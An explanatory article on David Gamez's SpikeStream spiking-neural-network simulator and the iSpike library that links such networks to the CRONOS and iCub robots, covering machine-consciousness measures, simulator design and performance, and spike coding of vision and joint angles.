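# SpikeStream and iSpike: David Gamez's tools for connecting spiking neural networks to robots

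## The two tools, their makers, and why the networks were given bodies

SpikeStream is an open-source program that simulates spiking neural networks, in which model neurons communicate, as brain cells do, by sending brief pulses (spikes) at particular moments. iSpike is an open-source C++ library that connects such a network to the iCub, a humanoid research robot the size of a small child. It converts the robot's camera images and joint angles into spikes, and converts the network's spikes back into joint angles that move the robot. David Gamez, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote SpikeStream at the University of Essex as part of a project to build a conscious robot. Edgars Lazdins, Andreas Fidjeland and Gamez developed iSpike a few years later at Imperial College London.

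In his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), Gamez reviews about ten existing simulators of spiking networks and explains why none met his needs. NEURON and GENESIS model the branching shape of each cell, which he did not need. NEST was fast but had no graphical interface. None had been designed to exchange signals with an outside device, and most simulated a fixed stretch of time and then stopped. A robot needs a network that keeps running while taking in new input. So Gamez wrote his own simulator, borrowing its basic architecture from an earlier program called SpikeNET, and tested it on networks of up to 100,000 neurons.

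By 2011, ordinary graphics cards could simulate tens of thousands of neurons in real time, and the bottleneck had become translating between spikes and the data robots use. A robot's sensors produce numbers and images, and its motors take numbers as input. Lazdins, Fidjeland and Gamez complain in *iSpike* that much of the earlier translation software was either not generally available or tied to proprietary hardware and uncommon robots. They meant their library to fill this gap.

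### Spikes, correlates and integration

In the neuron model that Gamez used at Essex, each neuron adds up its incoming spikes, weighted by connection strength, while the total gradually leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets to zero. For a short time afterwards, further input has no effect, and then it has a reduced effect. Many other artificial networks represent a neuron's activity only by its average firing rate, which discards the timing of spikes. Gamez kept the timing because it is closer to biology, because evidence was growing that the brain uses it to carry information, and because fine time resolution looked promising for controlling muscles. Modelling spikes can also save computation, since a neuron needs updating only when a spike arrives, although he concedes that this saving disappears when neurons fire often or have very many connections.

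Gamez's view of consciousness gave him another reason to stay close to biology. A correlate of consciousness is a feature of a physical system that accompanies conscious experience. Researchers mostly look for correlates in human brains, because humans can report what they experience. Ideally, they would find a list of features that are jointly necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and the obvious method is to remove candidates one at a time and see whether consciousness disappears too.

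But behaviour, including speech, is the only way to detect the change. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a patient's visual cortex with a silicon chip that does exactly the same job. The patient would still describe what moves and what stands still, whether or not they still experienced movement. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, objects that what people say could hardly differ so completely from what they experience. Gamez replies that people with Anton's syndrome are blind but sincerely insist that they can see.

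He therefore splits the candidates into two groups. Some, such as the brain's material, size or temperature, can in principle change without changing behaviour, so no experiment can settle whether they matter to consciousness. Others, such as activity in a particular brain area or the capacity for imagination, affect behaviour and can be tested. This is a problem for anyone working with a simulated network, which differs from a brain in exactly the untestable respects. Building the network from brain-like parts reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Any conclusion Gamez draws about a network's consciousness is therefore a prediction from some theory, and he presents it as one.

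The theory most important to SpikeStream is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's, which links consciousness to information integration, the extent to which the parts of a system carry information jointly. Tononi and Olaf Sporns proposed a measure of it called Φ (phi). To calculate Φ for a group of neurons, a researcher divides the group on paper into two parts, drives one part through every firing pattern it can produce, and records how varied the other part's responses are, then does the same in the opposite direction. The total for the two directions is high when the connections are strong and specialised, because different patterns in one part then produce different patterns in the other. It is low when the connections are weak or always have the same effect. The researcher repeats this for every possible division and finds the one with the lowest total, after allowing for parts of unequal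 size. The total for that division is the group's Φ. A group that can be divided into two unconnected parts has a Φ of zero, however active each part is.

In Tononi's theory, the group with the highest Φ is the conscious part of the system, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness. Gamez liked the measure because a computer can apply it to any network without someone first deciding which layer stands for emotion or memory. But he thought it was speculative, because Tononi had worked it out on networks of ten to twenty elements and then applied it to brain circuits with hundreds of millions of neurons.

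### From Essex to Imperial

Owen Holland and Tom Troscianko ran the conscious robot project, CRONOS, at the universities of Essex and Bristol. It was funded by the "Adventure Fund" of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Few large projects anywhere had been funded explicitly for machine consciousness. Gamez joined as Holland's doctoral student and worked on this doctorate, his second, from 2004 to 2008. He already had a doctorate in philosophy from Essex and a master's degree in information technology, for which he had written a smaller neural simulator, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. David Gamez*.

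Gamez credits Holland, Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe with building the robots. The physical one, also called CRONOS, has a life-size copy of a human skeleton, shaped by hand from a plastic that softens at 60 degrees and sets at 30. Its muscles are lengths of elastic shock cord that electric motors wind in and let out. It has one eye, a colour camera in the middle of its face, because a single eye makes visual processing far simpler and a few per cent of people manage perfectly well without stereo vision.

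SIMNOS is the virtual copy of this robot and runs in a physics simulator. It has 41 virtual muscles, reports 25 joint angles, and could run in real time on a personal computer with 300 loose objects in the simulation. Newcombe designed the method for converting SIMNOS's sensor readings into spikes and spikes into muscle lengths, and worked with Gamez on the link to SpikeStream. The corresponding interface for the physical robot was not ready in time, so every experiment in the thesis uses SIMNOS.

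Igor Aleksander of Imperial College was one of the thesis's two examiners. Gamez had applied Aleksander's theory of consciousness in the thesis, alongside Tononi's. After working as a commercial web developer, Gamez joined Aleksander in 2009 to work on methods for analysing neural networks. Imperial College London's page *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander, FREng* lists a joint paper from 2011 that compares a later version of Φ with liveliness, Aleksander's alternative measure of integration.

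From 2010 to 2012 Gamez worked with Murray Shanahan, also at Imperial, on another publicly funded project. Fidjeland and Shanahan had made NeMo, a simulator that runs spiking networks on graphics cards. When Fidjeland, Roesch and colleagues introduced it in *NeMo* (2009), they pointed out that a simulation connected to a body is useful only if it keeps up with real time. Gamez connected SpikeStream to NeMo, and the result was in effect a different program. According to the SpikeStream project page, version 0.1 is for CRONOS and SIMNOS, while version 0.2 uses NeMo for the simulation and iSpike to communicate with robots.

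Gamez was one of three partners on iSpike. On its *Documentation* page, which he built, he credits Lazdins with the first version. The partners had a draft paper in 2011 and published it in 2012. Fidjeland, Gamez and colleagues then described NeMo, SpikeStream and iSpike together in *Three tools for the real-time simulation of embodied spiking neural networks using GPUs* (2013), stressing that each also works without the others.

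The iCub's large advantage over CRONOS was that other laboratories had it. A group of European universities designed it to have the appearance and abilities of a two-year-old. It has 53 independent joint movements, cameras, microphones, and sensors for acceleration, rotation and force. Lazdins and colleagues tested iSpike only on the simulated version of the iCub, because Imperial's own robot was away for refurbishment.

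### The case for a body

A spiking network can run on a computer without a robot, as most models of the brain do. Holland's project began from the belief that human-like systems with bodies, carrying out tasks in the real world or a good simulation of it, are the best starting point for understanding how brains work and how consciousness emerges in them. The thesis doesn't test this belief about research strategy, and a fair test would need a rival project that tried the same thing without a body.

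Gamez also makes the more specific claim that a system with a more biological body is more likely to develop a human style of consciousness. A network on wheels might be conscious too, but not in a way much like ours. The claim is plausible, but bones and tendons are a small part of what a human body supplies to its brain. Gamez quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who traces the human sense of self to the body's chemical and immune regulation, which machines lack. SIMNOS had eyes, joints and muscles but no internal organs, so when Gamez wanted to give its network emotions, there were no bodily states for them to represent. As a stand-in, he used the emotion that an action would bring if the robot carried it out.

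A more modest benefit of realistic anatomy, and one that is easier to accept, is better training data. What a network learns depends on its input, and a body with human proportions and human-like muscles provides more realistic input than a simple motorized robot would.

The elasticity of the CRONOS body gives a more interesting reason. If someone pushes its arm down, the elbow flexes, the shoulder shifts and the spine bends and twists. The robot's own movements also spread through its body, so the same command moves the hand to a different place when it is carrying something. A controller that only corrects errors after they happen will handle this poorly. It needs to predict the load's effect and cancel it in advance, which requires some model of how the body will respond. The philosopher Rick Grush and the biologist Holk Cruse have both proposed that such predictive models are a key ingredient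 of consciousness, and Holland had a related theory about internal models of one's own body. He planned to use SIMNOS as CRONOS's internal model, in which the robot could "imagine" an action before performing it.

I find this the best of the arguments from anatomy, but the later work hardly drew on it.

Gamez's network moved only SIMNOS's eyes, which carry too little load to need anticipating. iSpike controls the iCub by setting joint angles directly rather than through elastic muscles.

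The thesis's main reason for giving a network a body is that it helps researchers describe what the network might experience. Gamez writes that anyone can analyse a set of randomly firing neurons for consciousness, but it is hard to say what the experience of such a system would be like, because its states have no systematic relationship to anything outside it. He calls a state of the network representational if it has a statistical or causal connection to other such states or to the data entering or leaving the system. In this sense, a group of neurons that fires when the camera points at something red represents red. The definition is very loose, and Gamez admits that even a stone that vibrates when struck represents the blow. A body and a world give the network many states connected to many different things, and an experimenter can change those things one by one while watching the network.

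Gamez discusses a similar idea in his survey of the field, *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008), in connection with John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling characters, without understanding any of it. One reply is that the characters would have meaning for the system if it could link them to images or sounds. Sensors provide such links. But Gamez allows that a robot with symbols grounded in this way might understand things without having any experience, so the argument is about meaning and doesn't show that the robot would be conscious.

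By the time of iSpike the stated aim had become more modest. Lazdins and colleagues present the tool as a way to get better brain models and more capable robots, and do not promise a conscious robot. They write that many people now doubt whether anyone can fully understand the brain apart from its body and environment, and they cite two works. Andy Clark, in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), argues that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, in a 2001 paper on vision, hold that seeing consists in knowing how one's sensory input would change as one moved. Only the second is a theory of conscious experience, and it had already influenced Gamez's choice of eye movements as the task for his network.

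Gamez's own thesis contains a serious objection to all this. He remarks that the amount of consciousness Tononi's theory predicts is largely independent of what the network does. The procedure for finding Φ replaces the normal activity of one part of the network with noise and measures the effect on another part, so the calculation doesn't involve the robot. If SIMNOS were disconnected and the connections inside the network were left unchanged, Φ would stay the same. A body could still affect Φ indirectly, since learning from a body changes the strength of connections, but a programmer could set the same strengths by hand.

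The reply is to separate how much consciousness a theory predicts from what that consciousness is of. Φ gives the predicted amount, and links to the senses and muscles help identify the content. In one recording of the eye-movement network, Gamez's analysis predicted some consciousness, but not of anything, because none of the active neurons in the part predicted to be conscious represented the senses or the muscles.

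This saves the argument from description but gives up the stronger idea that a body helps to produce consciousness, at least if Tononi is right. The argument from description is still not quite secure, because Tononi holds that the relationships among a system's own parts fix the quality of its experience. Gamez notes that this might give a different answer about what the network was conscious of. Gamez's test for representation is an addition to Tononi's theory.

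Aleksander's theory gives the body a much larger role. It requires what Aleksander calls depiction, in which the system combines what it senses with the position of its muscles to represent a world "out there". Certain cells in the monkey brain behave this way, responding to a spot of light only when the eyes point in a particular direction. Gamez made it a rule that a neuron in his network could count as conscious only if it shared information with both the visual layers and the layers that register or command the muscles, so no neuron could qualify without muscle signals.

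## How SpikeStream builds, runs and analyses a network

Gamez nearly adapted an existing simulator. SpikeNET, by Arnaud Delorme and Simon Thorpe, was very fast, but its free version had no delays on connections, let each neuron fire only once per run and had no graphical interface. SpikeSNNS avoided some of these limits, but it kept all pending spikes in a single queue, which made it hard to share the work among several computers. Gamez judged that reworking an existing simulator would take a lot of effort and might leave little of the original code, so he wrote a new one. He wanted a graphical interface because he expected to tune his network by hand, which meant watching the layers fire.

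### Updating neurons only when spikes arrive

The simplest way to simulate a network is to advance a clock by one step, recalculate every neuron, and repeat. With steps of one millisecond, each neuron needs 1,000 updates per simulated second, even if it receives no spikes. Event-based simulation recalculates a neuron only when a spike arrives. If a neuron has 40 incoming connections and each delivers one spike a second, it needs about 40 updates, a twenty-fifth of the work. With 1,000 such connections, or with 40 that each deliver 25 spikes a second, it needs about 1,000 updates and there is no saving. Neurons in the cortex can have up to 10,000 connections, so the method saves work largely because modellers use far fewer connections than brains do.

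The program can safely skip a neuron's updates only if it can later work out what happened in the meantime. This is easy for the leaky neurons in version 0.1 because they follow the Spike Response Model, in which each spike's contribution to the voltage fades exponentially and a neuron's resistance to firing again shrinks along a fixed curve.

All of this depends only on how long ago the spikes occurred. Suppose a spike adds 0.5 to the voltage, the leak has a time constant of 3 milliseconds, and another spike worth 0.5 arrives 3 milliseconds later. By then the first 0.5 has decayed to 0.18, so the voltage is 0.68. If the threshold is 0.6, the neuron fires. The decay between spikes takes a single calculation, whether the gap is 3 milliseconds or 300.

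In its normal mode, SpikeStream 0.1 keeps a clock and moves spikes once per time step, but it recalculates only the neurons and synapses that a spike has reached. A neuron updated this way can never fire spontaneously, as some real neurons do, so the program has a second mode that updates every neuron and synapse at every step.

### Version 0.1: databases and many machines

Version 0.1 keeps most of its information in four databases, which hold the network, patterns for training and testing, recordings of past runs, and a list of outside devices. The user edits the network in a graphical application that draws it in three dimensions and can show anything from all the connections at once to the details of a single synapse. Another program can also write a network directly into the databases, and SpikeStream will display and run it.

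When the user starts a simulation, SpikeStream launches several processes, on one computer or many, and gives each a group of neurons. At every time step, a process receives lists of spikes from the groups connected to its own. Each spike carries the compressed identity numbers of the sending and receiving neurons, which the program uses to find the right synapse. To delay a spike, the program places it in one of 250 buffers, one for each possible number of steps. The longest delay is therefore 250 milliseconds with one-millisecond steps and 25 milliseconds with 0.1-millisecond steps. A separate archiver records which neurons fired at each step, and Gamez needed those recordings for his later analysis of consciousness.

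The neuron and synapse models are separate pieces of code that SpikeStream loads when it needs them, so a researcher can try a different model without rebuilding the whole program. The database identifies each connection by the two neurons it joins, so no pair can have more than one connection in the same direction. This limit matters little when the model treats each neuron as a single point.

SpikeStream can exchange spikes with a robot in lockstep, with each side waiting for the other to finish the current step. This suits SIMNOS, where Gamez used it, because the virtual world can pause. A physical robot keeps moving while the simulator catches up, so SpikeStream also has a live mode, in which it uses real clock time to calculate the neurons and exchanges spikes without waiting.

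Gamez measured SpikeStream's speed on standard test networks that Romain Brette and colleagues had proposed for comparing simulators, using one or two 3.2 GHz Pentium IV computers. The networks had 4,000, 10,000 and 19,880 neurons, with about 322,000, 2 million and 20 million connections. The largest did not fit in one computer's memory, so it needed two. SpikeStream delivered between 800,000 and 1.2 million spikes a second on one computer and between 1.2 and 1.8 million on two, counting a spike once for every connection it travels along. He ran all the tests without learning, monitoring or recording.

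NEST, which he had rejected, was much faster. On two machines, it took one second to simulate one second of the 4,000-neuron network with connection delays of 1 millisecond, and 7.5 seconds with delays of an eighth of a millisecond. SpikeStream took 14 seconds with time steps of 1 millisecond and 30 seconds with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, regardless of the delay. SpikeNET's developers reported a speed equivalent to 19.6 million spike deliveries a second on an older, slower computer, but they used a different test.

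These networks were a hard case for an event-based program. Neurons in the smallest one fired about 79 times a second and had about 80 outgoing connections each, producing roughly 25 million spike deliveries per simulated second. At one firing per second, the total would have been about 322,000, well within SpikeStream's real-time range. The figure of 100,000 neurons on the SpikeStream home page is a limit on size and does not imply real-time speed. In version 0.1, that many neurons with 40 connections each, firing once a second, would produce 4 million deliveries a second, more than twice what two machines had managed.

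The tests also showed that the time step affects the network's behaviour as well as the simulation's speed. When Gamez shortened the step from 1 millisecond to 0.1, the average firing rate in the smallest network rose from 79 to 109 spikes a second. A researcher who changes the step to save time may therefore also change how the network behaves.

### Version 0.2: plugins and a graphics card

For version 0.2, Gamez replaced his own simulation code with NeMo. Fidjeland and Shanahan (2010) point out in *Accelerated simulation of spiking neural networks using GPUs* that large models need a lot of computation because of both the number of neurons and the number of connections between them. NeMo recalculates every neuron at every millisecond, and relies on the graphics card to do the same arithmetic for many neurons at once.

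Lazdins and colleagues put its capacity at about 100,000 neurons in real time and up to a billion spikes a second. This is far higher than version 0.1's capacity, though the networks and hardware differ too much for an exact comparison.

Updating everything at every step also removes the objection to neurons that fire spontaneously. NeMo's original neuron model, which Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003, can do this. It has two equations and a reset rule:

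v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

If v reaches 30, then v becomes c and u becomes u + d.

The voltage across the neuron's membrane, in millivolts, is v, and v′ is its rate of change per millisecond. I is the incoming current. A slower process, u, pulls the voltage back down, and u′ is its rate of change. The constant a sets how quickly u responds, and b sets how strongly u follows the voltage. After a spike, the voltage returns to c and u increases by d, which makes another spike harder for a while.

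With the common settings a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, and no incoming current, the neuron rests at v = −70 and u = −14, where both rates of change are zero. If a small input lifts v to −60, the first equation gives −2, so the voltage starts to fall back. If a larger input lifts v to −45, the equation gives +10. The voltage then climbs faster and faster because of the squared term, and the neuron fires. A modeller can change the four constants to produce a neuron that spikes regularly, one that fires in bursts, or several other types.

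Most other functions of version 0.2 are plugins, separate modules that create networks, add neurons or connections, run simulations or analyse the results. One plugin creates a block of neurons, and the user sets its dimensions and the percentage of each neuron type. Another makes random connections between two groups of neurons, with strengths and delays drawn from ranges the user chooses. A third makes connections that preserve the layout of one group in the next, as the visual system does. An importer reads tables of connections between brain regions and converts the length of each connection into a delay.

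The user then loads the network into NeMo, injects noise or a prepared pattern, and watches the neurons fire in the three-dimensional view. Turning the display off makes the simulation run much faster. To attach an iCub, the user opens the iSpike plugin, enters the address of the robot's communication server and links each sensor or motor channel to a group of neurons. Spikes from the robot can force the corresponding neurons to fire, or they can add current to the neurons, in which case the network's own activity also affects whether they fire.

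SpikeStream stores networks, archives and analyses in three MySQL databases. An archive records one network's firing patterns, and an analysis applies to one pattern in an archive, so deleting a network also deletes its archives and analyses. Users can save small networks straight to the database. Saving every change to a larger network is slow, so SpikeStream can keep it in memory, but the user must save it before recording or analysing it. SpikeStream has no backup function, so in the manual Gamez strongly recommends that users practise backing up the databases with a separate MySQL program.

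### Measuring integration

Version 0.2 comes with two analysis plugins, one for state-based φ and one for liveliness. Both work only with weightless neurons, a type that Aleksander had long used. A weightless neuron has a truth table that lists whether it will fire next for each combination of inputs. It has no connection strengths or voltage.

David Balduzzi and Tononi published state-based φ in 2008. It gives a value for each firing pattern in a group of neurons, whereas the older Φ gives one value for the group and its connections, whatever the group is doing. The calculation treats every previous pattern as equally likely and finds which of them could have led to the present one. The more the present pattern narrows the possibilities, the more information the group has generated. The group is then divided into parts and the calculation is repeated for each part, with signals from the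 other parts treated as noise. The difference between the results for the whole and for the parts is the information that only the whole group provides. As with the older measure, φ is this value at the group's weakest division, after an allowance for size.

If two neurons, A and B, each copy the other's last state, and A is now firing while B is silent, then B must have been firing a moment ago and A silent. The current pattern narrows four possible previous states to one, which is two bits of information. But A's state depends only on what B did, so on its own it gives no information about A's past, and the same is true of B. Because the parts contribute nothing separately, φ is two bits.

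Liveliness is defined first for single connections. A connection is lively if changing its signal would change what the receiving neuron does next. Suppose a neuron fires only when both of its inputs are active. If both are active now, switching off either would silence it, so both connections are lively. If neither is active, switching on just one would make no difference, so neither connection is lively. If a neuron instead fires only when exactly one of its two inputs is active, both connections are always lively.

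A neuron's liveliness is the number of lively connections leading to it, and neurons joined by lively connections form a cluster. The SpikeStream manual gives this formula for the cluster's liveliness:

λc = λtot × λtot / n²

λtot is the total liveliness of the neurons in the cluster, and n is the number of neurons. The largest possible total is n², when every neuron has a lively connection from every neuron, including itself. Four neurons with a total of 6 therefore score 6 × 6 / 16 = 2.25. If the same total were spread over eight neurons, the score would be only 0.56, so the formula favours compact, densely connected clusters.

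Liveliness and φ can disagree, as they do on one of SpikeStream's built-in test networks, which has four neurons. A and B send signals to each other, C and D do the same, and A also sends a signal to C. C fires when exactly one of its two inputs is active, and the other three neurons copy their single input. All five connections are lively in every state, so the four neurons form a cluster with a liveliness of 5 × 5 / 16 = 1.56, whereas A and B alone would score 1. Worked out by hand, φ is two bits for A and B but only one for the whole network, because dividing it into the two pairs cuts only the one-way link from A to C. If the most integrated group is the conscious one, as Tononi's theory holds, that group is A and B according to φ but all four neurons according to liveliness.

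Gamez and Aleksander compared the measures on a set of test networks in 2011. They found that liveliness approximated φ reasonably well for some connection patterns, and that its computing time grew far more slowly with network size than φ's did.

An exhaustive search for φ is slow because it must examine every group of neurons in the network and every division of each group. Even counting only divisions into two parts, a network of four neurons has 25 cases, one of 12 has 261,625, and one of 30 has about 100 trillion. Liveliness only requires checking each connection and finding the neurons that lively connections join, so it is practical for much larger networks. However, φ is too slow to calculate on those networks to check the liveliness results, and the four-neuron example is a reason not to assume that the two measures would match.

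Because both plugins work only on weightless neurons, neither can analyse the spiking networks that NeMo simulates. Aleksander's simulator, NRM, can train weightless networks, which SpikeStream can then import and analyse. With the plugins supplied, version 0.2 cannot measure the integration of a spiking network connected to an iCub as the robot moves. Lazdins and colleagues list φ and liveliness among SpikeStream's features without mentioning this restriction, so a reader might expect otherwise. The plugins also cannot repeat Gamez's analysis of his eye-movement network, which used the older Φ on spiking neurons.

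### Running it today

SpikeStream is still free to download under an open-source licence, but version 0.2 depends on software from around 2012. It uses CUDA 4.1, the January 2012 release of Nvidia's system for running general programs on its graphics cards. Gamez warns in the SpikeStream manual that other versions are unlikely to work. Without a suitable version of CUDA, NeMo runs on the computer's main processor, which is slower.

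Gamez had fully tested SpikeStream only with version 4.7 of Qt, the toolkit behind its windows and buttons. He tells Mac users to install MySQL 5.1.56 because of a bug that stops SpikeStream from working. The supplied Mac version cannot use the graphics card. A determined programmer could rebuild NeMo and SpikeStream for newer systems, since the source code is available. Gamez also distributed version 0.1 already installed on a virtual machine, which avoids most installation problems, but that version has neither NeMo nor iSpike.

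SpikeStream's home page describes no version later than 0.2. According to its code history on SourceForge, the companion library iSpike reached version 2.1 in March 2012 and last changed that July. It is unclear how many people use SpikeStream now. Gamez counted 140 downloads of version 0.1 by the time of his thesis, and the project's SourceForge page has no user reviews. Later users are harder to trace because an unrelated program has the same name.

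Other groups have continued to work on the same problem. Naveros, Garrido and colleagues (2017) describe *EDLUT*, a simulator for networks connected to real or virtual bodies. Like SpikeStream 0.1, it combines event-based and step-by-step updating, but it divides the work between ordinary processors and graphics cards. According to *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* (2023), the simulator GeNN can handle up to 3.5 million neurons on one high-end graphics card, and 100,000 in real time. NeMo's makers reported about the same real-time figure in 2011, though for different networks, so NeMo's speed may be less outdated than the software around it.

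## How sensor readings become spikes and spikes become movement

Software that connects a robot to a spiking network needs a rule for turning numbers into spikes, and neuroscientists disagree about which rules brains use. Lazdins and colleagues list four candidates.

In rate coding, a neuron's firing rate rises or falls with the strength of the stimulus. In temporal coding, the delay before the first spike indicates how strong the stimulus is. In rank-order coding, the order in which a group of neurons fires carries the information. In population coding, many neurons, each tuned to a different part of the range, together represent one value.

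Stretch receptors in muscles seem to use a rate code, which is slow to read. A neuron that fires 50 times a second produces one spike every 20 milliseconds, so estimating its rate takes a large fraction of a second. First-spike timing is much faster, and researchers have used it to reconstruct the image shown to a salamander's retina, though small timing errors can distort the result. Rank order coding tolerates such errors as long as the neurons still fire in the same order. Six neurons can fire in 720 different orders, but there is no clear evidence that any brain uses this code. Population coding can be combined with any of the others. In monkeys, the combined activity of neurons in the motor cortex closely follows the direction of the arm's movement.

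### The SIMNOS method

Newcombe's conversion method for SIMNOS combined a population code with a rate code. It first rescales a sensor reading to a value v between 0 and 1, and spreads N "receptors" evenly over that range. Each receptor responds most strongly to its own preferred value, and its response falls off on either side along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Gamez gives the preferred value μₙ and the width σ of the curve as:

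μₙ = n / (N − 1), for n = 0, 1, … N − 1

σ = 1 / (3(N − 1))

At each time step, the program calculates the height of the curve for every receptor:

p = exp(−(v − μₙ)² / 2σ²)

It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each receptor, multiplies it by a constant c, and makes the receptor fire if p is larger than the result. If c is 1, p is the probability of firing. Raising c to 10 makes every receptor fire a tenth as often, so the user can limit the maximum firing rate by adjusting c.

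To turn spikes back into a number, the program counts how often each receptor fired during a window of recent time steps. It then averages the preferred values, giving more weight to the receptors that fired more. With five receptors and c = 1, the firing probabilities for three sample readings are:

| Preferred value | Reading 0.5 | Reading 0.375 | Reading 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
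| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decoded value | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.265 |

A reading of 0.375 lies halfway between the receptors at 0.25 and 0.5, which fire equally often, so the average of their values weighted by firing is 0.375. The program must divide by the total firing to get this result. Adding 0.32 × 0.25 and 0.32 × 0.5 without dividing would give 0.24.

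The reading of 0.3 comes back as 0.265 because the curves are narrow and the nearest receptor dominates. This error is at most about a sixth of the gap between neighbouring receptors, so adding receptors reduces it. Gamez counts this as an advantage because resolution improves without any neuron having to fire faster.

The decoded value also has random error. Over a window of ten steps, a reading of 0.375 should make each of the two active receptors fire about three times. If one happens to fire four times and the other twice, the decoded value is 0.33. A longer window reduces this error but makes the output respond more slowly to changes.

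### From the robot to the network and back

iSpike replaces the random receptors with simulated neurons, and it adds a model of the retina. Data passes through it in a fixed sequence. A component called a reader collects camera images or joint angles from the robot, and an input channel converts them into spikes for the simulator. Spikes from the simulator go to an output channel, which converts them into a joint angle, and a writer sends the angle to the robot.

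The link to the robot is YARP (Yet Another Robot Platform), communications software that carries each stream of data through its own port on a network. Readers and writers can also use files. The example in the iSpike manual converts a stored picture into one second of spikes without a robot.

Input and output channels advance one millisecond at a time, in step with the simulator. At each step, the program collects a list of the neurons that have just fired. The readers run separately and keep the latest data in a buffer, so the network can continue while it waits for the next camera image.

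### Vision

The colour-sensitive cells in the human retina are densest at the centre of gaze. iSpike imitates this by resampling each 320 × 240 image in log-polar form, sampling it along rings spaced evenly in the logarithm of their distance from the centre. If one ring is 10 pixels from the centre and the next is 20, the one after that is at 40. This preserves detail at the centre of the image but loses most of it at the edges. Lazdins and colleagues knew of a more realistic formula but chose this one because it needs less computation.

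Next, iSpike imitates the retina's colour-opponent cells, which respond to one colour at the centre of a small patch of the image and are inhibited by another colour around it. For a cell excited by red and inhibited by green, the program makes a red and a green version of the image, blurs them by different amounts, and subtracts the green from the red. In a plain white area, red and green are equally strong and cancel out. A red spot gives a strong response, which weakens if green surrounds it. Other pairs of colours work the same way.

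The result is a map of numbers, one for each point, which iSpike can rescale to lie between 0 and 1. It feeds each number as a current into a separate Izhikevich neuron, the type that NeMo originally simulated. The neuron with the most current fires first and most often, and the one with the next-highest current usually fires second. A network can therefore use the firing rates, the first spikes or the firing order without any change to the conversion.

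This flexibility is useful while nobody knows which code the brain uses, but some codes are harder than others to read from continuous video. First-spike timing and firing order are clearest when all the neurons start from rest. Once the neurons are firing steadily, a network needs some signal to mark when a new image begins. Lazdins and colleagues didn't test whether a network could recover an image from the spikes under any of the codes.

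iSpike's retina model assumes daylight, so it leaves out rods, the cells that provide night vision. It includes the cells that respond steadily for as long as a stimulus lasts, which make up about 90 per cent of the retina's output cells, but not the roughly 5 per cent that fire briefly and are especially sensitive to movement. A network can still detect motion by comparing successive images, but iSpike doesn't supply a separate motion signal. It doesn't convert sound or touch into spikes either, although its developers planned to add both.

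### Joints and movement

Lazdins and colleagues used a population code for joint angles because they judged that reading an angle from a single neuron's firing rate or delay would take too long or give large errors. Each neuron has a preferred angle, and the joint's actual angle produces a bell-shaped curve of input current across the neurons, strongest for those whose preferred angles are closest to it. The user can widen the curve to match the noise in the robot's sensors.

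To move a joint, iSpike uses a set of receptors, each matched to one neuron in the network and one angle. Each receptor stores a number that rises by a fixed amount each time its neuron spikes and decays exponentially between spikes. The joint command is the average of the receptors' angles, weighted by these numbers. If the receptors for 10 and 20 degrees hold 3 and 1, and the others hold 0, the command is (3 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 12.5 degrees.

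Averaging smooths the movement because old spikes still count for a short time after the network changes its output. It also means the network has to select one movement before it acts. If a group of neurons representing −40 degrees and a group representing +40 are equally active, the joint goes to zero, which neither group represents.

In people and animals, the spinal cord also stores sequences of movements, such as those for running, which the brain only has to trigger. A chicken can keep running after losing its head because the sequence doesn't depend on the brain. Lazdins and colleagues left such sequences out because they would have been much harder to build, a sequence tuned for the real iCub would probably fail on the simulated one, and users who want sequences can include them in the network.

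### Accuracy

To measure accuracy, Lazdins and colleagues converted angles into spikes and straight back, then compared the results with the original angles. In tests reported in their 2011 draft, they varied the number of neurons from 2 to 100. For each number, they made 40 jumps between random angles from −45 to 45 degrees and tracked the error for 50 milliseconds.

With fewer than ten neurons, the typical error was more than 10 degrees. With about 50 or more, the error was generally less than one degree, and large populations took about 20 milliseconds to settle at that level. If 50 neurons cover a range of 90 degrees, neighbouring neurons represent angles about 1.8 degrees apart, so averaging gives a more precise angle than picking the most active neuron could guarantee.

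Another test used 25 or 100 neurons and jumped from zero to angles spaced half a degree apart. Even after large jumps, the error fell below five degrees within 10 milliseconds and below one degree within 15. Larger jumps took longer to settle because the spikes for the old angle fade gradually. If the old angle still has a tenth of the total weight, a 40-degree jump leaves an error of four degrees, and a 10-degree jump leaves an error of one.

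With 25 neurons, the error also rose and fell regularly across the range. This is probably because accuracy depends on where an angle lies between two neurons, which is also why 0.3 became 0.265 in the SIMNOS example. In another test with 50 neurons, fairly narrow curves gave better results than wide ones.

These results are good, but they measure only the conversion, because the decoder received exactly the pattern that the encoder had produced, with no network in between. A network has to generate its own motor pattern, and if that pattern is noisy or has two peaks, the joint will be less accurate than in these results.

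### Speed

The joint conversion was fast enough for real time. Lazdins and colleagues found 100 neurons more than enough for one joint, so 5,300 neurons are enough for all 53 of the iCub's joint movements. iSpike simulates these neurons on the computer's main processor rather than through NeMo. On a desktop with an Intel Core 2 Quad processor, it ran 1,000 neurons ten times faster than real time.

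Vision was much slower. Using one neuron for each pixel of the iCub's image takes 76,800 neurons, and the reported speed for that number was three times slower than real time. But the reported speed for a million neurons was 100 times slower than real time. If processing time rises in proportion to the number of neurons, 76,800 would run nearly eight times slower than real time.

Preparing the images was the larger problem. The iCub's camera delivers 15 frames a second, but iSpike could resample only four or five a second and needed 1.5 seconds to produce one colour-opponent map. At 50 × 50 pixels, it could resample 115 images a second and produce 14.7 maps a second, close to the camera's frame rate.

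Lazdins and colleagues reply that the slow processing often won't matter, because the latest image stays in the buffer and the network continues to receive spikes from it. They also suggest lowering the resolution and mention graphics cards as a possible remedy, but concede that fast movement or high resolution would still cause problems.

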